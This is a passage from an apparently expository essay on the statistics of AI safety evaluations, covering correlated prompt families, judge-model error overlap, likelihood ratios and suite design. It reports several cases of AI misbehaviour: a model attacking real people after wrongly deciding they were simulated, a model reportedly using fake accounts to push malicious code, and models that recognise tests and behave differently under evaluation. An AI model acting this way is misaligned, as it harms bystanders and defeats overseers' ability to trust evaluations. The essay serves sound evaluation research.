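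Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. Believing that nothing is real can therefore remove a reason for restraint, so a suite that encourages this belief could overstate how often a model does harm.

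The direction of the error matters more than the width of the interval. Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of real conversations, but recognizes every prompt in the invented suite as a test and flatters half as often there. The suite would then give a rate of 10%, with the same clustered interval as before (4.7% to 15.3%), which excludes the true rate. Using ten times as many families would narrow the interval but leave it centered on 10%.

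According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Either cause would produce good results throughout the suite, so more prompts of the same kind could not show which was responsible.

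### Judges that make the same mistakes

Scoring can also introduce a method factor. If one judge model scores the whole suite and tends to miss polite flattery, it lowers the measured rate in every family. Evaluators often add judges from other developers, hoping the judges' errors will cancel out.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such judges are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They judged 1,000 sentence pairs, each of which 100 people had already labeled, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of those people. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. By the design-effect formula, the panel was worth

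9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. The ceiling is 1/0.391, or about 2.6, for any number of judges with the same average correlation.

Because the judges' errors overlapped, a majority vote was right only 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

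Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. Errors were only slightly more similar within a family than between families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 votes. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, except for one unstable method that closed more of it on one data set but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

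Some of this overlap could come from ambiguous sentences, where a judge that disagrees with the majority may have a defensible reading. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 2.4 and 2.5 votes on two other sets of sentence pairs, and 2.0 on a task in which judges chose the better of two answers. Kohli did not test judges that score long conversations for sycophancy or deception, so the correlation of 0.39 may not apply to them. If it did, the three judges that Anthropic used for each transcript in Petri 2.0 would be worth about 1.7 votes.

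Judges' errors distort the average for the whole suite when they lean in one direction. If all nine judges instead misread one conversation as sycophantic and another as honest, the two mistakes cancel. Kohli also found signs of errors that lean one way. When all the judges were wrong, 51% of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction that most people had not seen, although only 16.5% of the pairs were contradictions.

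Contreras's judge models also rated answers differently from people. Their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in an answer, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. On responsiveness, models' self-reports agreed much better with the judge models (0.53) than with people (0.18), and differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. That comparison used 25 models and was barely significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests). If the result holds up, an evaluator who used judge models to validate self-reports would see the two measures agree partly because of something language models have in common.

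Comparing a judge's scores with human labels can expose a bias that affects the whole suite, but some comparisons miss it. Gupta and colleagues compared Bloom's judge with their own labels by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that scored every transcript two points too low could still have a rank correlation of 1, yet conversations that deserved a 7 or an 8 would fall below Bloom's threshold, making the elicitation rate too low for every scenario. To detect that error, an evaluator has to compare the share of transcripts that reach the threshold under the judge's scores with the share that reach it under the human labels.

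## From correlated results to degrees of belief

A standard error measures how precisely a suite estimates a rate. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much the results should change their beliefs about it. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a result under one hypothesis by its probability under a rival. Ratios from independent results multiply, so treating correlated results as independent can inflate confidence enormously.

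### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule for comparing two hypotheses is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a sycophancy rate of 5% or 20%, so the prior odds are 1. An honest answer has a probability of 0.95 if the rate is 5% and 0.80 if it is 20%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19. One honest answer therefore raises the probability of the 5% rate from 50% to 54%.

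The odds after one result become the prior odds for the next. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, uses this to show that the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. For any two results E₁ and E₂ and hypotheses H and H′, the combined ratio is

[P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | H′)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, H′)].

The right-hand factor is the ratio for E₂ once E₁ is known. It is guaranteed to equal the ordinary ratio for E₂ only if the two results are independent both given H and given H′.

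*Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) points out that results can be independent under a hypothesis but dependent under its negation. Suppose the hypothesis is that a system answers dishonestly 5% of the time, and the alternative is that the rate is 10% or 50%, with equal probability. Under the alternative, the first answer has a 0.70 probability of being honest. An honest first answer makes 10% more likely than 50%, which raises the probability that the second is honest to 0.76. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for single answers, 0.95/0.70 each, therefore gives 1.84 in favor of the 5% rate after two honest answers, when the correct ratio is 1.70.

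### One result copied ten times

Ten independent honest answers have a likelihood ratio of 1.1875¹⁰ ≈ 5.6 in favor of the 5% rate over the 20% rate, which raises the probability of the 5% rate from 50% to 85%. If the ten prompts are copies that always get the same answer, the first honest answer has a ratio of 1.19 and raises the probability to 54%. The other nine each have a ratio of 1 and leave the probability unchanged, because once the first answer is known, they are certain under both hypotheses. With a correlation of 0.3, as in the invented suite's families, the ratio for ten honest answers is about 2.0 under the beta-binomial model described below.

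The gap grows with the number of prompts. If all 1,000 answers in the invented suite were honest and independent, the ratio would be about 4 × 10⁷⁴. If each of the 40 families contained 25 exact copies, the ratio would be 1.1875⁴⁰, or about 970. A ratio of 970 is still strong evidence, but treating the copies as independent raises it to the 25th power.

### Rival hypotheses with the same predictions

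Even independent results cannot help choose between hypotheses that predict the same answers. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates this with a simulated agent that must reach a goal without stepping in lava. In each of 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails surround a bridge. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere, while another relies on the guardrails and fails without them. Both succeed on every test, so each success has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do all 1,000 successes combined. A single layout without guardrails would distinguish the two agents better than all 1,000 with them.

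Santos-Grueiro proves a general version. Suppose the tests cover a finite set of situations, and two hypotheses about a model predict the same behavior in all of them but different behavior elsewhere. No analysis of the test results can then separate the two, however large the sample. This can happen when a model responds to cues that distinguish tests from real use.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the predictions match. It doesn't show that a model with such double behavior is likely. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt clearly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Since the test results leave the odds unchanged, an evaluator's confidence has to come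 from the prior odds or from another kind of evidence.

In a related and more encouraging result, Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any behavior can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2*I*). Here *I* is the information, in nats, that a model's observations give it about which setting it is in, assuming both are equally likely beforehand. If the model could guess the setting with only 55% accuracy, *I* would be about 0.005 and the difference could not exceed about 10 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, the bound rises to 86 points, which is too loose to be reassuring.

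We can therefore estimate a rate precisely without being confident about what explains it. The invented suite's 10% rate is equally consistent with a model that flatters 10% of users everywhere and with the earlier example of a model that flatters less under test. Using 400 families instead of 40 would narrow the confidence interval to about 8.3%–11.7%, but it would not change the odds between these explanations.

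### Does varied evidence confirm more?

The idea that an evaluator should prefer new scenarios to more copies reflects what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. The thesis is intuitive but has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, studied it with a model that they also used in their 2003 book, *Bayesian Epistemology*. An instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it ignores the truth and gives a positive report at random with probability a. Two positive reports from separate instruments confirm a hypothesis more than two from the same instrument only if

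2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1.

The thesis can fail because agreement between reports is also evidence about the instrument. If a random instrument would rarely give a positive result, two positives in a row suggest that the instrument isn't random. This evidence can outweigh the benefit of independence when the instrument was doubtful to begin with.

François Claveau replied in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) that unreliable sources are often systematically biased rather than random. A source with a constant positive bias will repeat its first report, so asking it again adds no evidence. The table gives likelihood ratios under each assumption for two positive reports that bear directly on the hypothesis.

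| Chance the source is reliable | Chance of a positive report if unreliable | Same source twice, random errors | Same source twice, constant bias | Two independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 17 | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 20% | 11.7 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

If a source's bias is constant, two fully independent sources always provide stronger evidence than one source consulted twice. Constant bias is a better assumption than random errors for most test suites, since judge models tend to repeat their mistakes and near-copies of a prompt tend to get the same answer. If a source's errors were random, asking it again would be a sensible way to check it.

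Claveau also considered partly independent sources and found that a little more independence could sometimes lower confirmation, but only when a source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that these exceptions come from an inconsistent measure of partial independence. They disappear under a simpler measure.

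In another exception, testing one consequence of a hypothesis twice can confirm it more than testing two different consequences. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found that this happened for 28% of the possible parameter values when both reports came from one source, and for 18% when they came from independent sources.

One of their examples can be adapted to a test suite. Suppose that a generally sycophantic model would flatter users in 33% of prompt families, and other models in 1%. The judge is 75% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable judge has a 33% chance of calling everything sycophantic. If the judge reports sycophancy in the poem family, the probability that the model is generally sycophantic rises from 50% to 79%. A second report about the same family leaves it at 79%, but a report of sycophancy in a different family lowers it to 67%, because a biased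 judge is now the more likely explanation for two unlikely findings.

This exception shouldn't worry an evaluator who has a clean result. It can occur only when the tested consequence is less probable under the hypothesis than its absence is under the rival. If honest answers have a probability of 0.95 under the hypothesis of a low rate and 0.80 under the rival, their absence has a probability of 0.20 under the rival. Because 0.95 is greater than 0.20, a new scenario confirms the low rate more than a repeat does.

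Reliable sources also make mistakes, and biased ones may still respond to the truth. Osimani and Landes allowed for both in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* and found that the variety of evidence thesis failed in a smaller range of cases and held in most realistic ones. Their summary, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, gives the example of a reliable study that reports an effect 95% of the time when it exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A sponsored study always reports the effect when it exists. If we don't know which kind a study is, repeating it beats commissioning a new one only if sponsored studies have a false-positive rate below 21%, which would make them more informative than reliable ones. A judge that usually misses polite flattery is unlikely to meet the equivalent condition of being more informative than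 a reliable judge.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". It is a good rule for prompt families because most of its exceptions require either sources whose errors are random or hypotheses that make the observed results unlikely.

### No failures in 1,000 prompts

Safety evaluators often hope to see no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the results are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still compatible with n clean results at 95% confidence. For large n, that rate is about −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A thousand independent clean results therefore give an upper limit of about 0.3%.

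Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For an AI evaluation, that includes asking whether the judge would have recognized a failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that using the rule to assign a frequency can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives the highest plausible rate rather than an estimate of the actual rate.

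The limit also depends on what counts as one result. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked how often an evaluation protocol accepted a signal when there was none. It found no false acceptances among 20 components, which puts the upper limit on their rate at 13.9%. Dividing the same data into 54 finer units would lower the limit to 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as only descriptive.

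This example assumes that the invented suite has a true sycophancy rate of 1% and the same correlation of 0.3 within families. If the results were independent instead, the chance of no sycophantic answers would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

The beta-binomial model allows for the correlation by giving each family its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For an average rate μ and correlation ρ, its two parameters are

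a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

Here a ≈ 0.0233 and b = 2.31. The chance that all 25 answers in a family are honest is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + 24)/(a + b + 24) ≈ 0.939.

The factors rise from 0.990 to 0.999 because each honest answer makes it more likely that this family's rate is low. For 40 independent families, the chance of no sycophantic answers is 0.939⁴⁰, or about 8%.

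Putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent results is only a shortcut, and it gives 0.99¹²² ≈ 29%. The last column of the table shows how strongly a clean result favors a true rate of 0.5% over one of 1%.

| Calculation | Chance of no failures at a 1% rate | 95% upper limit after no failures | Likelihood ratio for 0.5% over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent prompts | 0.004% | 0.3% | 154 |
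| Beta-binomial, correlation 0.3 | 8% | 1.2% | 3.5 |
| 122 independent prompts | 29% | 2.4% | 1.8 |

The shortcut misleads because the effective sample size matches only the variance of the average. At a failure rate of 1%, the suite has 10 expected failures. Dividing by the design effect of 8.2 amounts to grouping them into about 1.2 independent bundles of eight, which gives about a 29% chance of seeing no failures. In the beta-binomial model, the 10 failures fall in an average of 2.4 families, because about half of the families with any failures have only one or two. A few families with many failures account for most of the variance, but one failure in any family is enough to prevent a clean result. Kaur likewise calls the shortcut a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model.

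The 8% is also approximate, because it assumes that failure rates across families follow a beta distribution. If 3.3% of families had a rate of 31% and the rest had a rate of zero, the average and the correlation would be the same, but the chance of a clean result would be 27%. If 0.3% of families always failed and the rest had a rate of 0.7%, the chance would be only 0.08%. These are the highest and lowest chances possible for this suite with that average and correlation, so the shortcut's 29% is too high for any distribution of family rates. An evaluator who trusts the correlation but not the beta shape should report an upper limit of 2.3%.

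An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because the scores are all zero and don't vary within or between families. The evaluator has to take it from other models' results, or from a similar suite on which some answers failed, and assume that it stays the same when failures are rare.

### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur uses likelihood ratios to calculate what a clean result can establish before anyone runs the test. The evidential ceiling of an evaluation is the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a limit on the amount of testing. The evaluator chooses a harm rate p for elevated risk and a lower rate rp for acceptable risk. A clean result on n independent prompts then multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

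[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

When harm is rare, both hypotheses predict a clean result, so the factor is close to 1. For 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench) and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77. The table gives the number of clean, independent prompts needed to favor the halved rate by a factor of 2 or 10.

| Harm rate under elevated risk | Prompts for a factor of 2 | Prompts for a factor of 10 |
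|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts and the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000, a clean result will less than double the odds that the true rate is half as high. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but that developers need other kinds of evidence about very rare ones.

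Kaur also finds that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong, on a logarithmic scale, as a result with one failure. A model with a 1% rate would average about five failures in 520 prompts, so even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. At 0.1%, one failure instead points toward elevated risk, and it is 1.7 times as strong as a clean result.

These figures assume independent prompts, and correlation can change them greatly. A clean result on the invented suite's 1,000 prompts favors a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of only 3.5, while a clean result on 458 independent prompts would favor it by a factor of 10. With families of 25 prompts, reaching a factor of 10 would take about 74 families, or 1,850 prompts.

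A skilled attacker can provide much stronger evidence per trial. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. Kaur warns that a hundred prompts from one expert count as a single trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the last answer.

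The same problem of units affects Kaur's Claude 2 example, where the 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% is based on the number of prompts. If a reader divided the four harmful cases by all 1,640 responses and treated the responses as independent, the interval would be about 0.07% to 0.62%. That would appear to rule out a 1% rate, which the interval based on prompts includes. According to Anthropic's model card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which suggests strong correlation within that prompt.

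### One policy for the whole test

The beta-binomial calculation still assumes that families are independent, so enough clean families could in principle overcome any doubt. That no longer holds if one hidden cause could make every family look clean. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analyzed this problem for police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). In their model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

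If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. The probability peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and falls to about 52% with thirteen, because so much agreement is more likely to come from a biased line-up than from accurate memories. Even when only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

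A perfect score on a sycophancy suite can have the same problem. With independent prompts and the earlier rates of 5% and 20%, we can add a 1% chance under each hypothesis that something makes every answer score as honest, such as the model recognizing the test or the judge being unable to detect flattery. Ten honest answers in a row then favor the 5% rate by a factor of 5.2. The factor peaks at about 21 after 26 honest answers, then falls to 1.6 after 100 and to 1.0 after 1,000. A model with a 5% rate would flatter the user about 50 times in 1,000 prompts, so a perfect score suggests that the test failed.

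If the favored hypothesis is instead that the model never flatters anyone, it predicts a perfect score, and the likelihood ratio levels off rather than falling as prompts are added. Let f be the chance that a sycophantic model would get a perfect score however many prompts the evaluator used. The ratio can't exceed 1/f, which is 100 if f is 1% and 5 if f is 20%.

Kaur makes a similar argument about models that recognize tests. Suppose a model infers that it is being evaluated and adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation, such as giving only safe answers. The model's safety then affects the results only through that policy. By the data processing inequality, the results can't contain more information about the model's safety than the policy does. If all safe models and 30% of unsafe ones would behave well under test, even knowing for certain that a model's policy is to behave well would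 multiply the odds that it is safe by only 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. That limit applies to all the tests governed by the policy combined, so their evidence doesn't add up as it would if they were independent.

This limit applies only to models that adopt such a policy, and experiments have had mixed results on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive testing could extract more information about rare harms. But when a model passes every prompt, the chance that an unsafe model would do the same can matter more than the number of prompts, and we cannot learn that chance from the suite's own results.

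## Designing and reporting suites that hold more independent evidence

Most of the invented suite's redundancy comes from the evaluator's decision to write 40 families of 25 prompts. New families would have added more evidence than new versions of old ones. But a tool can produce another version with almost no effort, while someone has to think up and check a new scenario. The best design therefore depends on the effort each requires as well as on the correlation within families.

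### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose each new family costs c₁ and each prompt within it costs c₂, which covers generating the prompt, running it and scoring the answer. A suite of K families with m prompts each then costs

B = K(c₁ + mc₂).

The variance of the suite's average is (σ²/K) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m], as before. Replacing K with B/(c₁ + mc₂) gives

Var = (σ²/B) × (c₁ + mc₂) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

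When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. One is ρc₂m, which grows with m, and the other is (1 − ρ)c₁/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of prompts per family is

m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a new family costs 20 times as much as a prompt and ρ is 0.3, m is √(20 × 0.7/0.3) ≈ 6.8, which rounds to 7. At these prices, the invented suite would cost as much as 1,800 prompts. The table shows what else the same money could buy.

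| Versions per family | Families | Total prompts | Effective prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 | 158 | 0.024 |
| 7 | 66 | 462 | 165 | 0.023 |
| 12 | 56 | 672 | 156 | 0.024 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 122 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 49 | 0.043 |

With seven versions per family instead of 25, the suite has fewer than half as many prompts but about 35% more evidence. Anything from 4 to 12 versions is nearly as good, so rough estimates of the costs and the correlation are enough to choose a number. Families of 25 would be best only if a new family cost about 270 times as much as a prompt.

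Medical researchers use the same formula when they assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, as *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* explains. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies it to repeated measurements of one patient. In its example, a patient costs six times as much as a measurement, and the formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per patient. A direct calculation showed that four measurements were cheapest and that three or five cost less than 3% more.

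At the other extreme, the only expense of adding new scenarios may be running them. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that it is then best to collect one response per prompt, using as many independent prompts as the budget allows. Some repeats can still help in calculating the margin of error. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a budget between different tasks and repeated runs, and use disagreements between runs to bound the error. On a programming benchmark, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6% for the same 1,100 outputs.

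### Estimating the correlation in advance

The formula requires a value for ρ before the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked whether earlier results can supply one. On GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school math problem from a template, the correlation within templates was 0.74. The standard deviation of a score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Qiu had predicted this kind of increase from a pilot on other questions. The pilot gave a ratio of 3.49, and the held-out data gave 3.52.

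The correlation was only about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. At a cost ratio of 20, the formula gives about 23 tasks per repository but only about three variants per mathematics template. An evaluator who used a correlation from the wrong benchmark could therefore choose a poor design, and Qiu cautions that the correlation also depends on the model. Both benchmarks measure skill rather than dispositions.

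A small pilot can be enough, but a very small one predicts less accurately. Errors in the predictions for ten templates ranged from −38% to +20% with six source questions, and from −11% to +16% with 15. On SWE-bench, the public results of three earlier systems were nearly as useful as those of ten for predicting how a typical new system's score would vary. A developer who tests many versions of a model can use each run as a pilot for the next.

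A pilot also helps in analyzing the results if the suite has few families. With ten mathematics templates, 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, and widening those intervals using the pilot's design effect raised it to 93%. When all 40 programming tasks came from one repository, resampling repositories never worked, because there was no second repository to compare.

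### What each design choice can fix

The budget formula deals only with correlation within families. Other causes of agreement need other remedies.

| Design choice | What it can reduce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated scenarios | The quirks of individual families | Effects of a shared format, judge or test setting |
| Several answer formats | Habits tied to one format | Habits that appear in every format |
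| Prompts where the trait and a habit lead to opposite answers, such as reverse-keyed questions | Habits the evaluator has thought of | Unsuspected habits, and a wish to look good |
| Independent graders | Errors peculiar to one grader | Errors the graders share |
| Evidence from outside the suite | Errors common to all the test answers | The outside evidence has errors of its own |

In the earlier invented example, all prompts shared 5% of the variance, which reduced the suite to 18 effective prompts. Suppose that shared variance comes from the model's habits in responding to one prompt format. If the evaluator divides the families equally between two formats, and the model's habits in them are unrelated, the shared variance halves and the suite has about 31 effective prompts. With four formats, it has about 51. Adding formats doesn't help if the 5% comes from the model recognizing a test,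 since it may recognize one in any format.

It can make sense to spend more of an evaluation budget on judges than on prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimated how much each source of error contributed to a safety score's variance, using three judge models and 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings rather than one of each reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The 141 responses came from four models answering only 36 prompts, so the analysis may understate how much the choice of prompts matters.

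Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges make. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends diverse test items, to limit the effect of shared idiosyncrasies. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies. It is mainly for capability tests and explicitly excludes tests of how models are likely to behave.

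An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows why some errors call for outside evidence. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for signs of that instruction in the answers to 196 harmful requests. When the instruction affected only some requests, the odd pattern of answers exposed at least 90% of the runs, at a 10% false-positive rate. When it affected every request, the same check caught only 35%, because the model resembled one that is simply more cautious. Comparing the result with the model's earlier level of caution caught 84% of those runs.

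That comparison works only if the model behaved normally in the earlier test. If the model has recognized every test, there is no record of normal behavior to compare with. An evaluator would then need other evidence, such as a review of real conversations or a study of the model's internal activity. The evidential ceiling limits how much evidence clean test results can provide, but Kaur notes that nobody has yet worked out an equivalent limit for interpretability findings.

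### Adaptive testing

Evaluators can also save money by choosing prompts for each model as the test goes along. This method, computerized adaptive testing, comes from human exams and has six steps:

1. Collect many models' answers to a large pool of prompts, and estimate each prompt's difficulty and discrimination.
2. Start the new model at an average trait level.
3. Select the unused prompt with the most information at that level.
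4. Run the prompt and score the answer.
5. Update the estimate of the trait level.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They calibrated the prompts on most of the models and then ranked ten others. The table shows how many prompts had been used when the adaptive ranking first reached a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from the full benchmark.

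| Benchmark | Total prompts | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation with the same number of random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.97 |

The savings were between 80% and 99.9% on the benchmarks where the adaptive method reached 0.90. But random selection did just as well on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where it needed only about 556 prompts. On AIR-Bench, the adaptive method's advantage disappeared by about 50 prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues think this is because the benchmark has few highly discriminating prompts, which the method soon uses up.

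They also see the success of small random subsets as a sign of substantial redundancy, but a good ranking from few prompts is weak evidence of that, as it was for the 75-item safety tests. Adaptive testing is also less suited to estimating one model's rate. It mostly selects prompts on which the model could go either way, so the share of sycophantic answers in an adaptive test is not the model's rate on the whole suite. The evaluator has to calculate that rate from the estimated trait level.

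### Why the most informative prompts can be near-copies

The information formula applies to one prompt at a time. Two versions of the poem prompt have almost the same difficulty and discrimination, so if one is the most informative prompt available, the other is probably the second most informative.

Suppose the 25 poem prompts have a discrimination of 2, all others have a discrimination of 1, and the model has a 50% chance of flattering the user on each. Each poem prompt then appears to provide 1 unit of information, and each other prompt 0.25. The adaptive test would choose all 25 poem prompts first and report a standard error of 0.20. But if each family has a testlet variance of 0.5, the poem prompts together provide only about 1/(0.5 + 1/25) ≈ 1.9 units, and the true standard error is 0.73. Twenty-five of the other prompts, each from a different family, would provide about 5.6 units and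 a standard error of 0.42.

More sophisticated selection rules can have the same problem. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) chooses grading criteria with a rule that gives less credit for information at ability levels the chosen criteria already cover. On one set of financial tasks, the rule reached a target with 49 criteria, while random selection needed 131. But it spreads the criteria over ability levels rather than topics, and its mathematical guarantee assumes local independence, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work to check with Q3. A simple safeguard is to allow only one prompt from each family until every family has been used.

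### Reasons to keep paraphrases

A suite can still include several versions of each scenario. The first few paraphrases reduce noise with little effort, which is why the formula gave seven. An evaluator also needs at least two versions of some scenarios to estimate the correlation within families.

Paraphrases also measure how much a result depends on wording, which repeating the same prompt cannot do. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.1's average ranking of values had a correlation of only 0.10 across paraphrases at temperature zero and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. A claim about the model's values based on one wording would have been badly misleading, however many times the researchers ran that prompt.

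Smaller effects are hard to find. In a five-day project in 2026, researchers used GPT-4o-mini to vary prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy in 26 ways, including formatting, typos and tone. They ran the varied prompts on 14 models. Most effects were inconsistent across models and tests, and bigger changes to a prompt did not reliably have bigger effects. In the sycophancy test, however, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original did. Presenting the request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models.

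The researchers worried about cherry-picking that one result from so many comparisons. They also had only seven original prompts, three of them about sycophancy. So although each model gave nearly 900 answers, the project is weak evidence about how wording affects sycophancy in other scenarios. It does suggest that wording can matter enough to be worth measuring.

Paraphrases are also worth keeping because they help find rare failures. If a model fails on 4% of the possible wordings of a dangerous request, one randomly drawn wording has a 4% chance of revealing the problem, while 25 independently drawn wordings have a 64% chance. The extra wordings are worth running when a scenario matters a great deal. An evaluator can run them as a separate search for failures, so that one scenario does not dominate the average.

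### When prompts are too varied

A suite can also be so varied that it no longer measures one disposition. Suppose a model overpraises users' work 18% of the time and accepts their factual errors 2% of the time. If half the prompts test each behavior, the average rate is 10%, which describes neither. A low correlation between two prompt families could mean that they provide separate evidence about the same disposition, or that they measure different ones. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to check whether models that do badly on some families also tend to do badly on others.

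Pooling items from different benchmarks can make a test worse even when each item is useful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models on TruthfulQA with a 25-item truthfulness test and got a correlation of 0.73 with the full ranking. When they spread the same number of items over all eight safety benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60. They recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

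A sensible compromise is to define the disposition, list the kinds of situation in which it could appear, and write several unrelated families of prompts for each kind. The evaluator should keep the proportion of each kind fixed when generating a new version of the suite. In Qiu's experiment with mathematics problems, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between samples. Holding the mix fixed raised this to 99%.

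### What a report should state

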